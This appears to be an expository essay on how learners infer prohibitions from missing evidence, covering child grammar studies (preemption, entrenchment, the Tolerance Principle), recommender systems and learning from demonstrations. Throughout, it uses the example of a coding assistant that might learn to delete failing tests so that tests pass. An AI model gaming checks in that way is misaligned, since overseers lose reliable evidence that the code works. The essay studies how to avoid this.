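Every sentence in the language had three words: a subject, an object and one of four verbs. The subject always came before the object, so there were three possible word orders, depending on where the verb went. No verb allowed the first order. One verb allowed both of the others, and two verbs allowed only one. The fourth verb appeared 18 times in an order it allowed and six times in the order that no verb allowed. It never appeared in the remaining order. The other verbs appeared in that order 27 times correctly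 and three times incorrectly. The learner had to decide whether the fourth verb allowed it too.

Two computer models made opposite predictions. A generative model, which estimates how sentences arise, learned from the correct sentences alone how often each verb occurred in each order. It predicted that the fourth verb didn't allow the missing order. A discriminative model, which only learns to separate correct sentences from incorrect ones, learned from labelled examples of both. It learned a weight for each verb, each order and each combination of the two. The missing combination had no weight because it had never occurred. But the verb and the order had each appeared mostly in correct sentences, so the model classified the combination as correct.

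Hsu and Griffiths then taught the language to 22 adults, using animated scenes and the same 96 sentences, 72 correct and 24 incorrect. They told one group that an adult character always spoke correctly and a child character always spoke incorrectly. The other group judged each sentence and then found out whether the judgement was right. Both groups had the same information about which sentences were correct, but only the first had reason to think the correct sentences came from someone speaking the language.

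The first group overwhelmingly rejected the fourth verb in the missing order, while most of the second group accepted it. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). Yet when participants described scenes in their own words, even the second group used the missing order in only 20% of their sentences with that verb. The second group had learned how the verb was normally used without concluding that the other use was wrong. A coding assistant could similarly learn to delete failing tests only rarely without learning to treat deletion as a mistake.

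The first group, which was readier to reject sentences, also rejected acceptable ones that it had already heard. The verb that allowed two orders had appeared correctly nine times in each order, but the first group accepted those sentences only 68% and 72% of the time, compared with 100% in the second group. Many in the first group said afterwards that they hadn't expected a verb to have two orders, so a mistaken expectation about the language had outweighed positive evidence.

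Hsu and Griffiths later repeated the experiment with 50 people and a second verb that allowed two orders, and then with 80 people and a language in which some words could contract. The main difference between the groups appeared both times. But the group with the adult and child characters also saw incorrect sentences, which may have made them more willing to reject a new one. When Hsu and Griffiths removed those sentences in another experiment, the difference was in the same direction but only marginally significant. All the participants were adults, so the experiments don't show whether children distinguish between kinds of sampling when they learn grammar.

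Other research suggests that people follow the size principle only loosely. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested it on judgements about which things share a property. People followed it more often when given explicit grounds to assume strong sampling, but they did not follow it consistently.

People seem to notice how surprising an absence is. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater, 2017) tested this in two experiments, in which participants judged whether absences were coincidences or part of a pattern. Their judgements were consistent with a simple Bayesian model, in which an absence is stronger evidence the less likely it is to occur by chance.

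### Rare but acceptable behaviour

All these calculations need a value for p, which may be impossible to estimate from an expert's recordings. If a behaviour is acceptable but very rare, the probability of not seeing it is close to 1, as it is for a forbidden behaviour.

Collecting more data can be a slow way to settle the question. Suppose a learner considers it equally likely that deletions, if acceptable, would occur once in a hundred failures or once in ten thousand. Starting from even odds that deletion is banned, it can be only 66% sure of a ban after 300 failures without a deletion, and only 73% sure after 3,000. By then the learner has practically ruled out the higher rate, but a behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand failures would probably be missing from 3,000 anyway.

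Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010), in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*, describe a learner that uses similar cases to judge how much variety to expect in a new one. For example, if someone has opened many bags of marbles, and each held only black marbles or only white ones, a single black marble from a new bag suggests that the rest are black too. A child could learn in the same way whether verbs tend to keep to one pattern or use several.

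Their hierarchical Bayesian model learns about individual verbs and about verbs in general at the same time. Each pattern has a number β, its overall share across the verbs, and a single number α represents how closely individual verbs keep to the overall shares. If a verb has occurred n times, k of them in a particular pattern, then for given values of α and β its expected future share in that pattern is (k + αβ)/(n + α).

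Suppose a child has heard "donate" ten times, but never in the pattern of "John donated the museum a painting". Suppose also that half of all uses of such verbs follow that pattern, so β is 0.5. If verbs mostly behave alike and α is 100, the expected share for "donate" is 50/110, or 45%. If verbs differ widely and α is 1, it is 0.5/11, or about 5%. The same ten sentences are therefore much stronger evidence against the pattern in a language where verbs differ widely. The model infers α and β from all the verbs together.

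People can learn this kind of general fact too. *Acquiring and Processing Verb Argument Structure* (Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus, 2007) describes an experiment, which Perfors and colleagues modelled, in which adults spent five days learning a language with eight invented verbs and two sentence patterns. In one version of the language, every verb occurred in both patterns, one seven times as often as the other. In the second version, seven verbs occurred only in the common pattern and one only in the rare pattern. The participants then heard new verbs, each four times in a single pattern. Those who had learned the first version used the new verbs in both patterns, while those who had learned the second mostly kept to the pattern they had heard.

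Perfors and colleagues gave their model the same training and found the same difference. When a new verb in the first version had occurred only in the rare pattern, both the participants and the more flexible form of the model used the common pattern nearly 87.5% of the time, its share in the language as a whole. A simpler form of the model, with fixed assumptions about α and β, used it only 60% of the time.

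The match is less exact than it looks, because the model received one example of each new verb and the participants received four. Perfors and colleagues chose one because the model, unlike people, never forgets. But a verb that followed the language's proportions would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of occurring in the rare pattern four times in a row, so the participants apparently gave little weight to a very surprising absence. They may have assumed that the experimenter had picked the sentences, in which case they could have learned little from the absence.

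Perfors and colleagues also gave the model counts of verbs such as "give", "explain" and "sing" from adults' speech to a child called Adam. They divided the recordings into five cumulative stages to imitate a child hearing more and more speech. In this version, the model could sort verbs into classes, without knowing in advance how many classes there were or which verbs belonged together. It learned to separate the verbs that used both patterns from those that used only one.

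At first, the model extended many verbs to patterns they had never occurred in. It did this less as the data included more examples of a verb, and also as the total amount of speech grew. It overgeneralised a verb that occurred once in the full set of recordings less than a third as much as one that had occurred once by the second stage. By the end, the model had learned more about other verbs. When Perfors and colleagues removed its ability to form classes, it overgeneralised more, though the general trends remained.

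This is a partial answer to Baker's paradox, since the model stops overgeneralising without any corrections and without ruling out everything new. But the model has a considerable advantage, because it counts only two patterns and can recognise both from the start. A child has to learn what the patterns are, and a program that looks for missing behaviours in recordings of programmers needs a way to determine what to count.

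Pooling could similarly help a coding assistant. Suppose recordings show that experts remove other kinds of obstacles, such as out-of-date files, at least one time in ten when they consider removal acceptable. If the same holds for failing tests, 30 failures without a deletion are enough for the assistant to put the probability of a ban at 96%, compared with only 57% at a rate of one in a hundred. But experts may retire features so rarely that they delete a failing test only once in a hundred failures, even though they consider deletion acceptable. There would then be a 74% chance of seeing no deletions in 30 failures. If that happened, the assistant would wrongly put the probability of a ban at 96%.

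## Choosing which situations count as missed opportunities

All these calculations take n, the number of opportunities, as given. In practice, someone has to decide which situations count, and that decision can change n by a factor of a hundred. Researchers on child language, for example, have disagreed for decades about which of the sentences a child has heard count as evidence against an error like "John laughed Sarah".

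### Two ways of counting

Under the entrenchment hypothesis, "he laughed", "stop laughing" and "she made him laugh" all count against "she laughed him", because each uses the verb in a familiar pattern. Under the preemption hypothesis, only "she made him laugh" counts, because it means what "she laughed him" would mean. "He laughed" doesn't mention a cause, so a speaker who says it has not passed up a chance to say "she laughed him".

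Preemption is most obvious with single words. Whenever a child might expect "goed", adults say "went". It is harder to identify with sentence patterns, because two patterns rarely mean exactly the same thing and many verbs allow both. English has "She told him the story" and "She told the story to him", so hearing "She explained the story to him" once is weak evidence against "She explained him the story". The speaker may have had another reason for that order. *Learning What NOT to Say* (Boyd and Goldberg, 2011) therefore describes preemption as a statistical process. Evidence accumulates only if speakers keep choosing one pattern in situations that would suit the other at least as well.

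The two hypotheses can give very different counts for the same verb. Suppose a child hears "laugh" and "sleep" 200 times each, including ten sentences like "she made him laugh" but only one like "she made him sleep". Suppose also that a verb that allows the short causative, as "roll" does in "she rolled the ball", appears in it once in every 50 uses, and that speakers expressing the causative meaning choose the short form half the time if the verb allows it. The table shows how strongly the absence of the short form favours a ban.

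| | "laugh" | "sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities under entrenchment | 200 | 200 |
| Odds in favour of a ban, from even odds | 57 to 1 | 57 to 1 |
| Opportunities under preemption | 10 | 1 |
| Odds in favour of a ban, from even odds | 1,024 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Both counts favour a ban on "she laughed him", but only entrenchment seems to give strong evidence against "she slept him". It overstates that evidence by assuming that one use of "sleep" in 50 would be a short causative. This child almost never hears anyone talk about making a person sleep, so the short form would have been rare even if English allowed it.

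Real verbs differ in the same way. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) reports verb counts from its language models' training data, about five million utterances from conversations between children and caregivers. "Laugh" occurred 1,781 times, 99 of them in sentences like "made me laugh". "Sleep" occurred 8,614 times, but only 33 of them were in such sentences. All else being equal, entrenchment predicts that "Mom slept the baby" will sound worse than "Mom laughed the baby", and preemption predicts the opposite.

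A more careful form of entrenchment also takes account of how common the missing pattern is. Boyd and Goldberg describe a version that Stefanowitsch proposed in 2008. His corpus contained 136,551 uses of verbs, including 3,333 of "say" and 1,824 in the pattern of "Dad told Sue something nice". If "say" followed the pattern as often as the average verb, it would do so about 45 times (1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551). It never did, so a learner could infer that "Dad said Sue something nice" is wrong.

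Boyd and Goldberg object that common verbs should then be hard to use in new patterns, but often they aren't. They cite "The python coughed her back out" and "Aladar swam his friends to the mainland". "Cough" and "swim" are very common without an object, but "the python coughed" is not another way of saying that it coughed somebody up. The calculation is also uninformative for a rare verb in a rare pattern, because the expected number of uses is close to zero.

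### Experiments with invented words

*How children constrain their argument structure constructions* (Brooks and Tomasello, 1999), the study that used invented verbs for spinning and ascending, also tested preemption. It included 96 children, 32 each at two and a half, four and a half, and six to seven. Some heard a verb only in sentences like "The cow is chamming", while others also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham". In the oldest group, children who had heard both kinds of sentence were less than half as likely to say "Ernie chammed the cow" as those who had heard only the first. Since all these children had heard the verb without an object, the comparison can't show whether those sentences had any effect of their own.

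Boyd and Goldberg tested whether it matters why a speaker used the rival form. Adults watched a screen showing two animals of the same kind, each with a word under it, and said which one had moved to a star. They could put the word before the noun, as in "the asleep cow", or after it, as in "the cow that's asleep". Some of the words were invented, and four of these, including "ablim" and "adax", resembled "asleep" and "afraid".

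Participants first watched the experimenter describe twelve scenes. The three experiments, which had 20, 20 and 21 participants, differed only in these demonstrations. When the demonstrations included no words like "ablim", participants put such words before the noun 62% of the time. When the experimenter used two of these words three times each in sentences like "The pig that was ablim moved to the star", participants did so only 24% of the time. The rate was 20% for the two demonstrated words and 28% for the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant.

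In the last experiment, the experimenter used the same two words after the noun just as often, but in phrases like "the hamster that's ablim and proud of himself". Participants now put the invented words before the noun 89% of the time. English doesn't allow "the proud of himself hamster", so the experimenter had to use the longer construction whether or not "ablim" could go before the noun. Participants apparently ignored these phrases as evidence about "ablim". Entrenchment can't explain this, because it would count both kinds of sentence equally.

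Yang argues that the participants were applying what they already knew about words like "asleep". "The pig that was ablim" would have confirmed that "ablim" was one of these words, while "ablim and proud of himself" would have suggested that it behaved like "proud". He adds that people tend to repeat constructions they have just heard, which would also reduce uses before the noun. Repetition can't explain the difference between the experiments, because each set of demonstrations contained six sentences with the word after the noun. Yang's argument about prior knowledge is harder to answer, because Boyd and Goldberg themselves say that adults already have a category for such words, while children have to learn it, and presumably need more than six examples.

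Artificial languages reduce this problem because learners don't know the rules in advance. Perek and Goldberg (2015) found that people tended to use verbs in new patterns when the context called for them, even though they could remember which patterns each verb had appeared in. Perek and Goldberg (2017) found that learners were much more cautious about doing this when one verb kept to a single pattern even where the other would have suited the message. They became more cautious with other verbs as well as that one. The absence of a pattern had more effect when learners could see a reason to have used it.

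*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara et al., 2023) compared the two hypotheses in five studies with adults and children. Participants learned invented words followed by short particles, such as "chila gos", and then rated combinations they had not heard, such as "chila kem". For some participants, the familiar combination was a rival to the missing one because it had the same or a similar meaning. For others, it had a different meaning, so it could count against the missing combination only under entrenchment.

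If the training had taught participants a restriction, they should have rated the missing combination lower for a word they had learned than for a new word. They did so in all five studies when the familiar combination was a rival with the same meaning. Samara and colleagues found no such effect when it had a different meaning. In three of the studies the statistical evidence favoured there being no effect, which is more informative than failing to find one. However, the studies used small invented languages and can't rule out a weak form of entrenchment that builds up over years of exposure.

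### Common and rare verbs

Studies of familiar verbs at first seemed to favour entrenchment. In one experiment, children aged between three and eight were more likely to use "vanish" with an object, as in "vanish it", than the more common verb "disappear". Preemption can also explain this result, because Boyd and Goldberg found that phrases like "make it disappear" were ten times as frequent as phrases like "make it vanish" in a large corpus of American English.

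Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, looked for cases where the hypotheses make different predictions. They wrote unusual sentences in two versions, one with a common verb and one with a rarer verb of similar meaning. They then asked people to rewrite any sentence they could express better. Eighteen out of 20 people changed "The magician disappeared the rabbit" to "The magician made the rabbit disappear", so that sentence had a clear alternative. People showed no such agreement about sentences like "The lifeguard swam the children to shore".

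Another 108 people rated sentences with 14 pairs of verbs on a five-point scale. The common verbs were on average about 16 times as frequent as the rare ones. When a sentence had a rival, the rarer verb was 0.45 points more acceptable, after allowing for how people rated both verbs in ordinary sentences. When there was no rival, the difference was practically zero. Entrenchment predicts an advantage for rarer verbs in both cases. When Robenalt and Goldberg left the ordinary sentences out of the analysis, the advantage in sentences with a rival fell to 0.28 points and was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

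The sentences in this experiment also followed several patterns, and those without rivals mostly followed one that English speakers extend freely. In a second experiment, Robenalt and Goldberg used 20 pairs of verbs in that pattern alone, with usable ratings from 43 people. Again, the verb's frequency mattered only when a sentence had a rival.

Sentences without rivals also received higher ratings overall, but the task itself made that likely. Participants copied a sentence unchanged if they thought it was already acceptable, so acceptable sentences were less likely to end up with an agreed rival. This selection effect doesn't explain why verb frequency mattered only for sentences with rivals.

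### Why the two counts are hard to separate

Studies based on counts from ordinary language have reached conflicting conclusions. Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues (2015), in *Preemption versus Entrenchment*, asked 72 people in each of three age groups (five to six, nine to ten, and adults) to rate sentences such as "Daddy giggled the baby". The two older groups rated errors less acceptable when the verb was more common overall. How often the verb appeared in the closest rival pattern made no detectable difference. The researchers point out that some rival patterns may be too rare for children to learn much from. In their counts, sentences like "Daddy made the baby giggle" made up only 0.4% of adult speech to children.

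The main difficulty is that every use of a rival pattern is also a use of the verb. A verb that is common overall is usually common in the rival pattern too, and in two earlier studies the correlation between the two counts was 0.7 and 0.9. When two measures are so closely related, a statistical model can't reliably show which one explains the ratings, and a small change in the data can reverse the result. Robenalt and Goldberg report that Ambridge's group first found that preemption explained nothing beyond entrenchment, then found the opposite in a later study with a larger corpus.

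Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, reanalysed data from five papers. They measured how strongly each verb was associated with a pattern, not just how often it occurred there. For sentence errors such as "She poured the cup with water", the preemption and entrenchment measures each predicted the ratings when used alone, but the researchers could rarely separate their effects.

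Errors with "un-", such as "unsqueeze", gave the researchers a better test. Entrenchment depends on uses of "squeeze", while preemption depends on uses of different words with the missing meaning, such as "release". A verb can be common even when these alternatives are rare. The researchers found separate effects of entrenchment and preemption. After combining all the studies, they concluded that both effects are reliable and that preemption seems to get stronger with age.

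Children's judgements of "un-" words fit this account of age. *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization* describes an earlier study in which five- and six-year-olds used verb meaning but showed no sign of preemption or entrenchment, while older children showed signs of both. According to *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, preemption predicted which incorrect forms nine- and ten-year-olds found worst. Entrenchment affected their judgements only of forms that do occur in English, including rare ones such as "unbandage".

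Adding more languages has not separated the hypotheses. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* tested speakers of English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and the Mayan language K'iche', again in three age groups. The combined effect of entrenchment and preemption appeared at every age in every language except K'iche', for which the researchers had little text to count, but they couldn't determine which of the two was responsible.

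The experiments are better evidence because the experimenter controls which sentences the learner hears. They mostly favour preemption, though the "un-" results are a reason not to rule out entrenchment. Ambridge and his co-authors suggest that both effects arise as learners try to communicate meaning, rather than from two separate mechanisms.

### The part played by meaning

Some of the restriction may come from what verbs mean rather than how often people use them. "Mom laughed the baby" presents laughing as something one person does directly to another, but laughter usually comes from within the person who laughs. A child who understands both the verb and the pattern could notice the mismatch without counting how often they occur together.

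Ambridge, Pine and colleagues tested this idea in 2009 in *A Semantics-Based Approach to the “no negative evidence” problem*. They had 72 participants (children aged five to six or nine to ten, and adults) rate incorrect sentences in which the cause was more or less direct. Participants found "The funny man's joke giggled Bart" less unacceptable than "The funny man giggled Bart". Both sentences use "giggle" with an object, so the verb's frequency can't explain the difference. On this account, children gradually learn the meanings of verbs and patterns and reject combinations that are too incompatible.

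Boyd and Goldberg agree that a verb has to fit the pattern, but doubt that meaning explains everything. English speakers say "the magician banished the woman" but not "the magician vanished the woman", "tell him the news" or "guarantee him the news" but not "explain him the news", and "the sleepy boy" but not "the asleep boy". Someone could always propose a finer difference in meaning to account for each pair, but a child would still have to learn which differences matter. But the study of five languages found that verb meaning also affected ratings, so counts of missed opportunities probably explain only part of what speakers know.

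### Yang's case and the replies to it

Yang thinks counting missed opportunities is the wrong approach. Besides the false negatives in his adjective counts, he points out that preemption should work in both directions. Children hear "green" before a noun thousands of times but rarely or never in a phrase like "the car that is green", so by that logic they should conclude that the longer phrase is wrong. He also found that children avoid the supposed errors from a very early age. In 1.9 million words of children's speech, at an average age of just under three, words like "asleep" occurred about 2,300 times. Only one came before a noun, and it was "alive", which some adults also use that way.

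Some of these objections depend on what Yang counted. One of his examples of a relative clause is "do you have anything that is sharp?", but English doesn't allow "sharp anything", so the speaker had no choice between the two forms. Boyd and Goldberg's last experiment suggests that people disregard such cases. Similarly, someone who says "the green car" hasn't passed up a good opportunity to say "the car that is green", because the short phrase is the usual choice. A stricter count would therefore avoid some of the wrong bans.

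But it would also leave even less evidence, since Yang found only 65 relative clauses to begin with. Learners could compensate by pooling evidence from similar words, as Boyd and Goldberg's participants did, but children would first have to work out which words to group.

Adults may provide more evidence by rephrasing what children say. Boyd and Goldberg count this as a form of preemption, since the adult expresses the child's meaning in a different way. They cite a study in which adults rephrased up to two-thirds of the errors made by five two-year-olds, although four of the five had college-educated parents and being recorded may have encouraged the adults to rephrase. Rephrasing can't explain how children learn about "asleep", because an adult can't rephrase an error that the child never makes.

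Yang's alternative, in which children group "asleep" with words like "here", needs a limit on how many exceptions a rule can have before a child should give it up. Under his Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to N items stays productive (learners extend it to new items) only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. He bases the principle on evidence that exceptions slow people down when they process words that follow the rule.

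For a class of 100 items (N = 100), the limit is 100/4.61, or about 21.7 exceptions, so the rule holds with 21 exceptions but not 22. French adjectives usually follow the noun, but in about 200,000 sentences of speech to children, Yang found 20 that came before it. Eighty that follow the noun would be enough to support the general rule, and he had found at least 120 about halfway through the sample. With about 120 irregular verbs, the English past tense rule needs roughly 680 regular ones. Larger classes can have more exceptions but a smaller proportion of them. The limit is about 40% for 12 items and 14% for 1,000.

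Yang applies the principle to 12 adjectives like "asleep" in speech to children. Eight occur with modifiers of the kind found in "right here", as in "wide awake" and "fell right apart". The other four never do, so in the worst case they are exceptions. The principle allows up to 12/ln 12, or about 4.8, exceptions among 12 items, so a child can still extend the pattern to the whole class, along with the ban on putting such words before a noun. Yang acknowledges that a simple majority rule would give the same answer, so this case doesn't test the formula.

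The principle still relies partly on absence, since a word that never appears in the pattern may count as an exception even if the learner just hasn't heard it often enough. But exceptions count against the rule as a whole, and a rule that holds despite them can extend to words that should have remained exceptions.

This could lead a coding assistant to delete failing tests, which is the mistake it needs to avoid. Suppose recordings contain 12 kinds of obstacle. Experts delete eight of them, including unused functions and out-of-date files, but never the other four, which include failing tests. Four exceptions are within the limit of 4.8, so the rule "delete obstacles" would extend to failing tests. If the experts had deleted only seven kinds, leaving five exceptions, the rule would not survive. Whether the assistant deletes tests would then depend on how someone had divided obstacles into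 kinds, and not on how many times the experts had left failing tests alone.

### Counting opportunities in an expert's recordings

A machine learner can apply the equivalent of preemption by counting the situations in which the expert had an aim that the missing behaviour would have served, but did something else. Fixing the bug that makes a test fail is evidence against deleting the test if either would have achieved the programmer's aim. Opening a test file to read it doesn't count, just as "he laughed" isn't evidence against "she laughed him".

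The aim has to be described at the right level of generality. If it is "fix the fault", deleting the test is not an alternative, because the fault would remain. But if it is "get every test to pass", fixing the fault and deleting the test both succeed, so the expert's choice between them is informative. This broader aim is also the one that could lead the assistant to overgeneralise.

The expert must also have been able to choose the missing behaviour. Boyd and Goldberg cite an experiment in which 14-month-old infants watched a woman turn on a light with her head. Most infants used their heads too if her hands had been free, but used their hands if she had been holding a blanket around herself. Similarly, if a system prevented programmers from deleting files, a recording from it shouldn't count as a missed opportunity to delete a test.

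Narrowing the count doesn't necessarily weaken the evidence. Suppose the recordings contain 300 failures, but deleting the test would have served the programmer's aim in only 60. If programmers who considered deletion acceptable would delete three tests in all, their deletion rate would be 1% over the 300 failures and 5% over the 60. The absence of deletions would then favour a ban by about 20 to 1 on the broad count and 22 to 1 on the narrow one.

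The broad and narrow counts give different results when the mix of situations changes. Suppose the recordings gain another 3,000 failures, and deleting a test would not have helped in any of them. If the learner keeps using the 1% rate, the broad count makes a ban look practically certain. The narrow count still gives 22 to 1, because the new failures added no opportunities to delete a test.

The drawback is that someone has to work out the aim in each case. Robenalt and Goldberg didn't count how often each verb appeared in a truly competing sentence, because that would have meant checking tens of thousands of examples by hand. "She made him cry" competes with "She cried him" only if she caused the crying directly, which a reader can't tell from the words alone. Recordings of programmers may include the task they were given and the messages they wrote about each change, which would settle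 some cases, but programmers don't always write down what they were trying to achieve.

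## Checking why an expert did not do something

Knowing a programmer's goal doesn't explain why they chose one way of achieving it. Deleting a failing test might also have achieved the goal, but the programmer might have repaired the code for reasons unrelated to whether deletion is wrong. The table lists five reasons, other than a behaviour being wrong, why it might be missing from an expert's recordings. Counting opportunities carefully addresses only the reason in the top row.

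| Reason | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| No occasion | Nobody retired a feature, so no test became obsolete | Count only situations in which deletion would have helped |
| Cost | Deleting a test requires a colleague's approval, and repairing the code doesn't | Look at projects without that requirement |
| Habit | The programmer always repairs the code but would accept a colleague's deletion | Show the programmer a deletion and ask |
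| Ignorance | The programmer has never heard of the marker that labels a test as a known failure | Look at programmers who have used the marker elsewhere |
| Filtering | A reviewer removed sessions that ended with fewer tests than they began with | Ask what the company discarded |

Filtering is especially hard to detect because it leaves no trace in the recordings that remain. Suppose again that programmers who consider deletion acceptable delete one failing test in a hundred. If 300 sessions each contain one failure and no deletions, the evidence favours a ban by 20 to 1. But if a reviewer would have removed 95% of the sessions with a deletion, the same 300 sessions favour a ban by only 1.2 to 1. The reviewer may have removed them because deletion was wrong, in which case the company discarded explicit negative examples.

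### How expert recordings differ from what children hear

Children recover from overgeneralisation under conditions that expert recordings often lack. One condition is that speakers share conventions about which expression to use in place of another, so they say "made the rabbit disappear" rather than "disappeared the rabbit".

Programming problems, by contrast, usually have many right answers. If a certain kind of fault has 50 equally good repairs, and experts choose among them at random, about 18 of those repairs will not appear in recordings of 50 such faults.

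Children also hear common words many times, but a company studying how experts handle an unusual kind of failure may have only a few dozen recordings of it.

The people around a child mostly follow the same grammar, so one speaker's quirks have little effect on what the child learns. Personal habits matter much more in recordings from only three programmers. If the same manager trained all three, their recordings may provide little more evidence about what other experts accept than one programmer's would.

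Finally, adults simplify their speech for young children, but nobody removes the sentences that would make poor training data from a year of family conversation. Companies often select expert recordings much more deliberately because they want good examples to copy. This selection can improve the examples but also make it harder to learn from what is missing.

Engineers can ask a programmer why they kept a test, which gives them an advantage over a three-year-old, who can't ask an adult whether "laugh" has a causative use.

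### Options that people never saw

Developers of recommender systems, which suggest things like films and songs, have studied one of the innocent reasons in detail. They often have records of what people chose but not of what people disliked. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a system that recommended television shows using only viewing records. Someone who didn't watch a show may have disliked it, not known about it or been busy at the time. But the system can't ignore unwatched shows, because most of the evidence about what people dislike is probably among them.

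Their solution is to treat every unwatched show as unwanted, but with low confidence. The system is trained to predict 1 for each show a person watched and 0 for each show they didn't. The squared error of each prediction is multiplied by a weight of 1 + αr, where r is the number of times the person watched the show. Hu and his co-authors found that α = 40 worked well, which gives a weight of 1 to a show someone never watched and 41 to a show they watched once. The weakness is that all absences have the same weight, even though people are far more likely to have heard of some shows than others.

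*Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) estimates the probability that a person saw, or was "exposed" to, each item. For example, if a New Yorker has never visited a restaurant, that is better evidence of dislike when the restaurant is in New York than when it is in Las Vegas. In the model, people can't choose an item they haven't seen, and whether they choose one they have seen depends on their preferences.

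The calculation is simplest in the yes-or-no version of the model that *SamWalker++* (2020) describes. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that someone has seen an item and a 0.5 chance that they would choose it if they had. The probability that they saw and rejected it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the probability that they never saw it is 0.8. If they didn't choose the item, the probability that they rejected it is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%, so a system that treated every unchosen item as rejected would be wrong about 89% of the time.

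An absence is even weaker evidence of rejection when the person would probably have liked the item. If the chance of choosing it were 0.9, the probability of a rejection would be only 2%. Liang and colleagues give the example of a listener who enjoyed the band Florence and the Machine but had no record of playing "Dog Days Are Over", the band's biggest hit in the data. Under their model, she probably hadn't come across the song, but she probably disliked a similarly popular one by Katy Perry. She had actually played "Dog Days Are Over", but the researchers had held that record back to test the model.

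This seems to contradict Chomsky's suggestion that an absence is informative when the behaviour was expected, but the two cases differ in what the learner already knows. A surprising absence suggests that the person rejected the behaviour if the learner is sure they had the opportunity, but it suggests that they had no opportunity if the learner is sure the person would have liked it.

Ignorance also limits how much the learner can find out from any one expert. Suppose only one programmer in five has heard of the marker for known failures, and those who have heard of it use it in half of all failures if they consider it acceptable. If one programmer handles ten failures without using the marker, the likelihood ratio in favour of a ban is only 1.25 to 1, because the programmer has probably never heard of it. A thousand more failures handled by the same person without the marker would add almost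 nothing. If ten programmers each handled ten failures without using it, the ratio would be about 9 to 1.

The gains from modelling exposure were small. Liang and colleagues compared their basic model with the method of Hu and his co-authors on records of songs played, papers read, papers bookmarked and places visited. On a standard measure of ranking quality, their model scored 0.263 for songs, compared with 0.255 for Hu's method, but 0.116 for places, compared with 0.118. Using the topics of papers to estimate which ones a scientist had come across raised their model's score for bookmarks from 0.159 to 0.165.

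The results were also highly sensitive to the assumed probability that people had seen an item. If somebody picks this number without estimating it, the conclusions may depend more on that choice than on the data. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) argues that the method remains biased even when it has the correct exposure probabilities. One reason is that it gives more weight to items people are likely to have seen, so it doesn't measure error evenly across all items.

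### Experts who always give the same answer

An expert's habits can mislead a learner even when the expert knows all the options and never makes a mistake. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove this for questions where any of several right answers will do. Their examples include mathematical proofs and computer programs, which people can write correctly in very many ways.

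Suppose one candidate rule for answering a question accepts s answers, another accepts s + 1, and only one answer satisfies both. The larger rule is correct, and the expert always gives the shared answer. A learner might assume that experts choose at random from the answers they accept, as the size principle requires. It could then use maximum likelihood, which picks the rule that makes the recordings most probable.

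The smaller rule gives the shared answer a probability of 1/s, and the larger rule gives it 1/(s + 1). Maximum likelihood therefore picks the smaller rule after a single recording and never switches. When the learner chooses at random from the answers this rule accepts, it is right with probability 1/s, because only the shared answer is correct.

With s = 10, the learner is right 10% of the time. After 100 recordings, the wrong rule makes the data about 14,000 times as probable as the right one does, so more recordings increase the learner's confidence without making it more accurate. This happens because the learner counts answers as missing that this expert would never have given. The smaller rule appears to fit better because it leaves only nine accepted answers missing, compared with ten under the larger rule.

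The learner could allow for favourites by considering every way of choosing among the accepted answers. A policy that always gave the shared answer would then fit the recordings perfectly and also be right. However, Joshi and colleagues show that considering every way of choosing creates a different problem on new questions.

Suppose one rule accepts only repairing the code, another also accepts deleting the test, and every recording shows a repair. A policy that repairs the code in the recorded situations and deletes the test in all others is consistent with the second rule, and its likelihood is as high as that of a policy that always repairs. If there are 10,000 equally common situations and only 100 recordings, the policy that sometimes deletes is right at most 1% of the time when deletion is wrong. This is a worst case, since maximum likelihood could equally well select the policy that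 always repairs. The proof shows that high likelihood alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but a learner that treats similar situations alike could do much better.

Maximum likelihood works if the expert's way of choosing belongs to a small set of policies that the learner knows in advance. But the learner must then model the expert's habits as well as what is correct. For mathematical proofs, this would mean modelling how a particular student writes, down to wording and punctuation, even though the learner only needs to know what counts as a valid proof.

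### Choosing answers that many rules accept

Joshi and colleagues propose an alternative that makes no assumption about how the expert chooses among correct answers. The learner gives every candidate rule a starting weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the rules that accept each answer and gives the answer with the highest total. It then sees the expert's answer, but not whether its own was right.

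The learner updates the weights after each question as follows:

- If a rule rejects the expert's answer, its weight becomes zero.
- If a rule accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.
- If a rule accepts both answers, its weight stays the same.

In the example with s and s + 1 answers, the shared answer has a total weight of 2 and every other answer has 1. The learner therefore gives the shared answer from the start, without finding out which rule is correct. For the same reason, a coding assistant choosing between "repair the code" and "repair the code or delete the test" would always repair the code.

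The doubling step uses a limited form of indirect negative evidence. When the expert's answer differs from the learner's, rules that reject the learner's answer gain weight. But rules that accept both answers keep their weight, so the learner doesn't treat its own answer as wrong merely because the expert gave another.

If the expert is correct, this learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes on N candidate rules, however many questions it answers. The total weight never increases, because the learner chooses the answer with the most support, so the rules that double can't have had more weight than the rules that drop to zero. The true rule always accepts the expert's answer, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes, its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the initial total of N.

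With 1,000 candidate rules, the learner therefore makes at most nine mistakes. A simple majority vote among the rules that still fit the recordings makes at least 499 in the worst case. The vote eliminates rules that reject the expert's answer, but it never gives extra weight to rules that reject the learner's answer.

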